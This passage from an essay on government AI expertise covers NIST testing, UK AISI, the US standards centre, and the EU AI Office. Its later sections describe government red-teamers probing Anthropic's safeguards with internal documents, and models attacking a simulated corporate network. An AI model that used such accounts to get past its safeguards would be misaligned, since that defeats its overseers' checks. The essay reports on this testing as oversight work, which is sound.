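false matches. NIST therefore tests searches of large databases separately. In 2018 Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, reported results from 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. A year later NIST tested nearly 200 programs from almost 100 developers and found that the accuracy of most of them varied between demographic groups. A single company would struggle to make such a comparison, because it has neither its rivals' software nor the government's collections of photographs.

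The best facial recognition programs are now very accurate. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that in early 2023 the French company Idemia scored 99.88% in a test on 12 million mugshots. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced another top result in NIST's database searches. The company says its errors in one border test fell by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. Companies choose which results to advertise, but buyers can compare them with NIST's own tables.

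British police forces have used NIST's results in this way. Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) reports that two forces knew from NIST's tests that their software used a high-performing algorithm. They then asked the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test how well the software worked in operational conditions.

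The laboratory later tested the program that police across Britain use to search about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that when the right person was in the database, the program found them in over 99% of searches. But Quinn reports that when the right person was not in the database, the program still returned a candidate in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

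The government has since bought a replacement from Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) says the choice depended partly on how bidders' programs performed in the government's own tests, and the laboratory's findings will help determine the settings police use. But even good testing may not lead to good decisions. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces had successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

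Government testers have also helped to write standards. ISO (2024) published rules for measuring and reporting how biometric systems perform for different demographic groups. Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved* lists Patrick Grother of NIST and Arun Vemury of the Department of Homeland Security among the contributors, alongside academics and company researchers. Grother had gained the expertise he needed from years of running these tests, not from selling face-recognition systems.

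Face recognition is unusually easy to score, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. A frontier model may write a legal argument or a long computer program, and experts can disagree about whether the result is good. NIST's experience with hidden data and fair comparisons is still useful for such models, but someone has to work out what to measure.

### The move into companies

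While government laboratories were improving their tests, the people who built the most capable systems were moving to companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured this shift in a 2023 article in *Science*. According to MIT IDE's summary, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, they found that industry increasingly dominated computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. They combined data on university graduates and staff, conference papers, model sizes and results on 20 benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do).

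| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Industry's share of the ten largest AI models, averaged over three years | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Time that industry, alone or with universities, had the leading model on a benchmark | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

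Companies also hired eight times as many AI professors as they had in 2006. Not all of these hires built frontier models, since a PhD at a large company might work on advertising or maps. The figures for the largest models are more relevant, and by 2021 companies were building almost all of those.

Recent figures are similar, although they use a different measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a list of notable models from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Epoch's staff choose models that are state of the art, historically significant or widely cited, so the list is not complete. Of the 95 models on it from 2025, companies produced 87, companies and universities together produced five, and universities alone produced one. OpenAI had 19 models on the list, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

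Universities still publish most AI research. They produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 12% from government institutions and 11% from industry. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reported that articles with company authors received about twice as many citations as others. But according to Stanford HAI, the number of industry publications among each year's 100 most cited fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. Companies may be keeping more of their important results private, though the recent figures could change as citations accumulate.

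Some talent also appears to be returning to universities. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the Stanford report, says that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and that the new graduates went into academia instead of industry. If that continues, governments will have more independent experts to call on, but few of them will have trained a frontier model, because few universities can afford to.

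### Why companies gained the know-how

Money is part of the explanation. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. In 2019 Google's parent company spent $1.5 billion on a single subsidiary, DeepMind. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting "priced out".

OpenAI shows how cost pushed AI research towards business. It began in 2015 as a non-profit so that it would not need financial returns. In 2019 it created a company that could pay investors a limited profit, because it wanted to spend much more on computing power and staff. Public alternatives for computing were small. In Canada, demand for AI chips on the national research computing service grew 25-fold after 2013, and the service could meet only about a fifth of that demand.

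Large companies also had a head start with data, because their products collect it from millions of users. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* lists data among companies' main advantages, along with computing power and skilled people.

Training a frontier model also requires practical engineering that is hard to learn on a small system. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it predicts its training data well. The largest models need thousands of chips working together, and Stanford HAI reports that some training runs last more than 100 days. Engineers have to divide the model among the chips, keep data moving between them and recover from failures.

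Meta has published unusually detailed accounts of this work. When it trained OPT on about 1,000 chips in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures forced engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. By 2024 it was training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 chips. It recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, but software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. A university group with 50 chips might understand every equation in Meta's papers and still have little practice at keeping such a large run going. The physicists at Los Alamos similarly underestimated the engineering that a bomb would need.

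Companies also paid much more than universities. OpenAI's tax filings show that it paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still a non-profit. In 2018 a dean at the University of Warwick complained that technology firms were "sucking the juice from the universities". Computing power added to the attraction of higher pay, because researchers who wanted to train the largest models had to join the companies that had the chips.

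### What companies publish

Much of the basic science is public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. Google released TensorFlow and Meta released PyTorch, software tools that universities use widely. Some companies release a model's weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run, modify and test it. A government laboratory can study such a model without asking its developer.

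But weights do not show how the developer made the model, and many developers do not release even the weights. In 2025 developers most often released notable models through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the company's own computers. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it fully open for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their most expensive models. According to Fudan University, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

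Companies also have little reason to publish failed experiments. An outsider who reads only about the successful method may not know which step was essential or what went wrong when engineers left it out. Some of that knowledge is tacit, as it was in weapons design, and some is in documents that the company keeps private.

Some of this know-how is still public, however. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the data and code for its OLMo models. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, although Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters (weights), mainly because the institute selected its training data carefully. These benchmarks do not prove that the two models are equally capable, but a government that wanted to train its own experts could start with OLMo as a complete public example.

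Experts' knowledge can also go out of date quickly. The world's computing capacity for AI has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about 36-fold in three years. An engineer who left a frontier company three years ago may never have worked on a training run of the current size. How much of that engineer's judgement is out of date is less clear, since someone who has seen many experiments fail may still ask good questions about a new one.

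The older technologies had some of the same pressures, but governments were in a stronger position.

| | Frontier AI | Nuclear power or aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Companies pay for almost all the largest training runs | The US Navy paid for much of the development of water-cooled reactors |
| Practical skill | Engineers learn on their company's chips | Westinghouse engineers learned on a naval reactor at a government laboratory |
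| Pay | Companies outbid universities | The AEC paid contractors to employ reactor engineers |
| Secrecy | Companies decide what outsiders can see | The AEC decided which companies could see reactor data |
| Pace | Computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year | Airports still use the landing system that ICAO adopted in 1949 |

The difference in secrecy may matter most to a standards committee, because governments that want to know how companies train frontier models now have to ask the companies, unless the law lets governments require them to disclose it.

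### China's state-backed laboratories

China is a partial exception to the claim that frontier AI is a private creation. Its government supports several large AI laboratories, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In 2021 the Beijing academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The model used only some of its parameters on any given input, so the comparison overstates the difference in scale, but the academy's researchers still gained experience in training a very large system.

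In China, the state also supports private developers. Quartz reports that government investment funds have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. Z.ai, one of the country's leading developers, grew out of research at Tsinghua University, a state institution. Government institutions produced about a quarter of China's AI publications in 2024.

Even so, companies have produced most of China's recent leading models. Epoch's list has 30 Chinese models from 2025, including 11 from Alibaba and four from DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a hedge fund. Tsinghua University contributed to four of the 30. Officials may gain influence over a company by funding it, but they do not learn how to train its models that way.

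China could therefore nominate someone from a state-backed laboratory who has trained large models, though perhaps not the country's best. An American nominee with similar experience would probably have gained it at a company.

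## Since 2023: governments hire AI experts from companies

Governments that lack people who have trained a frontier model can try to hire them. Britain and the United States both created offices to test frontier AI in November 2023, and both recruited some of their staff from the companies whose models they would test. The European Union followed in 2024. The argument that government nominees must depend on companies rests partly on the assumption that governments still lack this expertise. If this hiring works, that assumption will no longer hold.

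### Britain's AI Security Institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalls that they told him AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. That November he announced an AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025.

The institute had roughly 100 staff from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. According to a Bloomberg column in Mint that September, it had more than 100 technical staff alone, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and others from universities and AI safety organisations.

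Some of the institute's best-known people never worked for a frontier AI company. Adam Beaumont, its interim director, was a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ has worked on codes and computer security for decades, so the British government already had some relevant expertise, mostly about threats. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that tries to get past models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard.

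Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. Many gave up company pay packages worth millions of dollars. Someone who left a job paying $2 million a year would earn about $1.8 million a year less in government, even on the top salary.

Published figures for the institute's budget differ because they count different things, and so do those for its much smaller American counterpart.

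| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| £360 million | Government backing for UK AISI, apparently over several years |
| £240 million | What the government gave UK AISI in 2025 |
| £66 million | UK AISI's annual budget |
| $10 million | The US centre's annual allocation |
| $15 million | The US centre's funds for 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan |

£66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times article. That is nearly nine times the American allocation, or six times if the loan is included.

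The institute's pay limit probably depends more on what a government is willing to pay an official than on the size of the budget. One hundred salaries of £145,000 would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the £66 million budget. The institute also has to pay for computing power and outside research, but it could afford to pay a few engineers much more if ministers allowed it.

Money would not solve every problem, because the institute has no regulatory power and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their most advanced models. A researcher who joins from OpenAI knows how the company trained its models until they left, but does not learn through the institute how the company trains its next one.

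### The US centre from 2023 to July 2026

President Biden's Commerce Department put the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the measurement agency that tests face-recognition software. The institute's best-known technical hire was Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety in April 2024 (Cooper 2024, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*). His job was to design and run tests of frontier models.

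Christiano had led the OpenAI team that worked on making language models behave as people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded a research non-profit, whose project for testing companies' models became METR, a separate evaluation organisation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, four other people joined the institute's leadership with him. They came from universities and government, and none had worked for a frontier AI company.

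In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main role stayed more or less the same. Christiano also stayed, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes him as head of AI safety in July 2026. It says that CAISI's technical staff are widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington, but that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. If UK AISI has about 100 people, CAISI would have about 30.

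The centre has had much more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, but he lasted four days. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused to let the armed forces use its models without restrictions. The defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

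Accounts of Burns's departure differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else. An official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Transformer reported that the White House removed him, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted when it realised where he had worked. The department has given no other reason, so his work at Anthropic remains the most likely explanation.

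His replacement, Chris Fall, had spent most of his career in government science. He had worked for more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research and run the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after his appointment, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. The administration did not say why. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would be the centre's acting director.

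Fall's short tenure suggests that the centre's problems went beyond suspicion of people from AI companies. In June the Commerce Department had barred foreign users from Anthropic's most advanced models, citing national security. Fall attended technical meetings with the company, and his staff appear to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline. But according to Transformer, presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision, and the centre's evaluations had little influence on it. In July the White House started a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, but left the centre off the list of participants, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

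### Silence, a new name and the White House

By then the centre had also stopped publishing its results. In May the Commerce Department removed a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing assessments, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The centre had published more than 40. The administration was moving model testing into a classified system run by national security agencies. Companies would still submit models, but the public would see few of the results.

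On 4 October President Trump told the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Within about a week the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

On 12 October Reuters cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The report did not name the three, so it isn't clear whether Christiano was one of them. Six months earlier, at about the time Burns left, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre.

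Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published on 8 November, cites two former officials who said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The two asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The centre still had no permanent director and was not publishing reports. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped.

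### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 within its digital policy department and planned for about 140 staff. That figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technology specialists, so it is not comparable with Britain's 100 or so technical staff.

European Commission staff must normally be EU citizens, which rules out most engineers at the American companies. An American like Davies could not easily have taken the equivalent job in Brussels. The office has also hired many of its specialists on fixed-term contracts, which may put off people with secure jobs in industry.

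But the EU has legal powers that UK AISI lacks. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that break the rules. It can therefore ask how a company trained a model instead of relying on what a former employee remembers, but it still needs people who can tell whether the company's answer is complete.

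The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of outside experts to advise the office. The Commission can ask them to carry out evaluations. Panel members must be independent of AI developers, which avoids a conflict of interest but excludes anyone who currently works on a frontier model at a company.

### Former employers and future ones

Shares in a former employer are the simplest conflict of interest to deal with. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded and now chairs UK AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. By May 2026, according to the New York Times, it could soon be worth $900 billion, or 225 times as much. At that valuation, £10,000 invested at the start of 2023 could have grown to as much as £2.25 million, though less in practice because selling new shares reduces existing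 holders' portions of the company. An official with such a stake would gain or lose a lot of money depending on how the government treated the company.

Future jobs are harder to police. Some staff at UK AISI call their time there a "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. That does not suggest she did anything improper in government, but officials who hope to work for a company may hesitate to embarrass it. They may also think that finding a serious flaw in its model is the best way to show their skills, so the prospect of a job could make them either more lenient or stricter.

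A government tester hired from an AI company no longer draws a company salary, unlike the Boeing engineers who made findings for the FAA. But the tester may have to examine models made by the former employer's rivals. Those rivals could reasonably worry that the tester is biased, or that their secrets will reach a competitor when the tester changes jobs again. UK AISI's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, which help protect secrets but don't address bias.

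Experts can come under political suspicion without an actual conflict of interest. Burns lost the American job before he had time to favour anyone. A week before the news of his removal, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that a Biden adviser had brought in staff with ties to a non-profit whose funders included a major investor in Anthropic. Some people called this a conflict of interest. If suspicion extends to anyone connected to a company's investors, the government will have few experts to choose from, because the same donors fund much of the research on AI safety.

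Short stays also waste training, because a new tester has to learn the institute's tools and the government's security rules before being of much use. Meanwhile, knowledge of how to build models goes out of date. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. His understanding of why models misbehave has probably stayed useful longer than any knowledge of how OpenAI organised its chips.

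UK AISI's staff work on new models when companies release them, and sometimes earlier, so they keep learning how to test models even as they lose touch with how companies build them. After a few years, someone hired as a builder may have become mainly a very good tester. That person might be quite useful to an expert standards committee when it discusses tests, but less useful when a company claims that a safeguard would be impossible to build.

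### The case for hiring them anyway

The best reason to hire from companies is that governments have few other ways to get tacit knowledge. People who have worked on a frontier training run know which shortcuts engineers take under pressure, and they may notice when a former colleague avoids a question.

Governments also hired from regulated industries before AI. Nunzio Palladino had designed reactors for Westinghouse long before he chaired the US nuclear regulator. But he could learn the trade at government sites such as Oak Ridge, and his regulator could ask national laboratories to check a company's calculations. A former OpenAI researcher in government has no comparable public laboratory that trains frontier models.

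The companies seem to want capable testers. Davies says they fix the problems his team finds and report back, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. One possible reason is that companies have little to fear from a tester without legal powers. Still, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave Mythos, its powerful hacking model, for safety testing in April 2026, and it might not have had that access without staff who could use the model well.

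New York State is trying to rely on university researchers instead of hiring from companies. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes a state testing programme based at Binghamton University, with more than 80 New York scientists and computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership. The programme should have fewer conflicts of interest than one staffed by former company employees. But its scientists can study only what companies make public, so they may not see a dangerous model before its release.

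### Where to put the US centre

Supporters of moving the American centre closer to the White House argue that its findings would then reach decision-makers. An official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. The Associated Press also reports an argument that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The case for the move is serious, given how little say the centre had over Anthropic's models in June.

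Britain offers some support for it. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works closely with the intelligence agencies. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart, though neither can give orders to companies. UK AISI keeps much of its research private too, but publishes enough for outsiders to judge its work.

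Critics of the American arrangement fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that the technology industry disliked. Without published reports, outsiders would struggle to know whether this had happened. The reporting line also runs partly to Cairncross, one of the officials who reportedly stopped publication. If CAISSI staff served on an expert standards committee, colleagues from other countries might wonder whether the staff were giving their own technical opinions or the president's views.

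Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to another department. Transformer's sources mentioned Energy, War (formerly Defense) and State. One reason is that the Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault with a profitable industry. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors, had a similar conflict until Congress broke it up in 1974.

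The Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. It also owns Los Alamos and Sandia, which still design and maintain nuclear weapons, and Oak Ridge, which was set up to help develop them. Staff at these laboratories have security clearances and can judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon would work, which few people at an AI company could do or would be allowed to. They have far less experience than company staff of training frontier models, so the centre would still need to recruit from companies. The department might also be reluctant to criticise its supercomputing partners.

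Congress could give the centre much of this benefit without moving it. The nuclear regulator is also outside the Energy Department, but it has the budget to commission work from the department's laboratories. The AI centre could not commission much with $10 million a year. One draft bill would authorise $100 million. Another, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law but raise its funding to only $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. That bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, but only to another part of the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, a move was unlikely soon.

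A newer proposal would give the main job to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to let the NSA examine powerful models before release and tell it how they had trained them. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and a company would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed the deadline, the company could go ahead with the release. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic sponsor, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances for this work.

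The NSA trained its own experts in computer security, so it relies less on hiring from AI companies for that part of the job. The bill would also give NSA staff information about model training that UK AISI's researchers do not get, but it would make still more of the testing secret. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and members of both parties have formed a new group to work on AI safety laws.

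## Since 2023: what government experts have contributed to AI tests and standards

Government experts have contributed most to AI safety in computer security and nuclear weapons, two fields that states already had expertise in before AI. They still learn mostly from developers about how to build models. Their influence on written rules is harder to measure, because standards bodies publish little about who drafted what.

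### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI began testing AI models' hacking skills in 2023, at first only by asking chatbots questions. It moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level challenges. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

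These challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack on a company strings many steps together across several machines. UK AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first looking around to controlling the whole network, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. If a model had one try at each step and succeeded 90% of the time, it would finish in only

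0.9³² ≈ 3%

of attempts. Models can retry a failed step, so their real chances are better than this, but the sum explains why a long sequence can separate models that all do well on short challenges.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

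Anthropic could have built a similar network itself, but its rivals and customers would not have trusted its comparison of the models. As Epoch AI noted, sceptics accused the company of exaggerating how dangerous its model was. UK AISI had run the same simulation on models from several developers. In May 2026, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6. So Anthropic was right that its model was a large advance, but a competitor was not far behind.

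The institute could also send its findings to the National Cyber Security Centre, which it works with. The centre is the part of GCHQ that advises British organisations on protecting their computers.

The main weakness of these tests is that they quickly become too easy for new models. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, but the institute could not tell by how much, because the two models solved nearly all of its longest tasks. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more. If a standards committee wrote specific test tasks into a rule, the tasks might be too easy before the rule was approved. A rule about how to choose tasks and report results would last longer.

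### Nuclear secrets

Testing whether a chatbot would help someone build a nuclear weapon requires knowing whether its answers are right. Most people with that knowledge have worked for the governments of nuclear-armed states, and the law forbids them to share it.

American law is unusually strict about nuclear secrecy. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that officials normally have to decide to make information secret, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes certain nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private person working from public sources. In 1979 the government used the act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had used interviews and public material, but the government argued that the danger came from combining the ideas. It dropped the case later that year after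 a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the argument.

Zhang and Henderson think a court might well apply the same rule to a chatbot's answers. A company that wrote its own weapons questions and correct answers could have the same problem. Hiring a retired weapons designer would not solve it, because the designer could recognise a dangerous answer but could not legally explain the danger to colleagues without clearance.

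Anthropic went instead to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons. They combined what each knew in several steps:

1. From April 2024, NNSA specialists tried to get dangerous answers out of Claude. They worked in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).
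2. After about a year, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels emails.
4. Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial test prompts, a figure that FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives. This meant that it did not have to show the government its users' conversations.
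5. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined the program in response.

According to Anthropic, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that it missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts.

These percentages also reveal what the test contained. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so

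harmful share × 5.2% = 3.8%

which makes the harmful share about 73%. If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful, of which the classifier missed 11, and only about 81 were harmless.

Eighty-one harmless conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, Anthropic would have needed 299 harmless prompts with no false alarms, the same number as the metal specimens in the aircraft handbook. Even a low rate matters in real use, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics is harmless. Among 100,000 such people, a 1% error rate would produce 1,000 false alarms. Anthropic found some false alarms when it began using the classifier, including conversations about news from the Middle East. A second program,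 which reviewed flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless.

Even so, this is the best example in AI of a contribution that only a state could make. A company can hire hackers, but hiring nuclear experts would not free it from the Atomic Energy Act's limits on sharing nuclear weapons information. The arrangement still depended on politics. After President Trump ordered federal agencies in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Smaller developers may never get such help. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a regular procedure, especially for companies that release their models' weights, since nobody can recall weights once they are public.

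### What testers still need from developers

Government testers still know much less about design. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave the British and American testers who looked for weaknesses in its safeguards: early versions of the safeguards, models with the safeguards removed, internal documents on how they worked, and its classifiers' scores for each attempt to get past them.

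The testers found serious problems, and Anthropic rebuilt part of its system in response. The company benefits from praising a partnership that makes it look responsible, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how many weaknesses outsiders found. Its account suggests that the testers were skilled and that they would have found less without the documents. American nuclear regulators also needed Westinghouse's design data to check the AP600 reactor, but Anthropic chose to cooperate, whereas Westinghouse could not get its reactor approved without supplying the data.

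A developer also decides which version of a model the government sees. UK AISI's result for Mythos Preview rose from 3 completions in 10 attempts to 6 in 10 when Anthropic supplied a newer version. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before. If Anthropic had withheld it, UK AISI would have reported in good faith on a weaker model than the one the company had.

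### Incident records and legal powers

Governments have only just begun to collect records of AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. Neither the EU nor California has had time to build up anything like aviation's accident files.

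The American government has stronger legal powers than its voluntary testing agreements suggest. According to Zhang and Henderson, the energy secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer whose model they suspected of revealing nuclear secrets. The Commerce Department went further in June 2026 with an order against Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) reported covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic responded by switching off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone.

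Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used this power to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. They published neither the order nor their reasons. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and that these weaknesses were minor and also found in other companies' models.

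The order showed that a government could stop a frontier model within hours, but other developers could not learn from it what safeguards would have been good enough. Reactor licensing decisions and air accident reports normally give reasons, which a standards committee can turn into rules.

Executive Order 14409, also from June 2026, created a more regular process but kept much of it secret. It directs national security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. If a model crosses a classified threshold, its developer is asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected "trusted partners". Participation is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

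If the test tasks were published, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers could learn from them. But the rest of the testing need not all be secret. NIST, for example, publishes the methods and results of its face-recognition tests while withholding the photographs. The Federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's work. Their staff can handle secrets, and their contracts restrict work for outside clients, so they have no financial stake in a developer's result. The extra review would take time, which matters if the government has only 30 days.

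### Who writes the rules

| Document or body | Who holds the pen | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's guidelines on misuse | Staff of the US institute | Anyone may comment on drafts |
| Joint tests by AI institutes | Staff of the institutes | Outside contractors and researchers |
| EU Code of Practice | 13 independent experts | Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaigners |
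| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Experts nominated through national standards bodies | National bodies vote on drafts |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts nominated through European national standards bodies | The European Commission requests the standards |

Government staff had most control over the American guidelines. NIST published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) in the name of the US AI Safety Institute. It recommends ways for developers to reduce the risk of people using their models to cause serious harm. The practices are voluntary, as NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* explains, and the public had until 15 March 2025 to comment.

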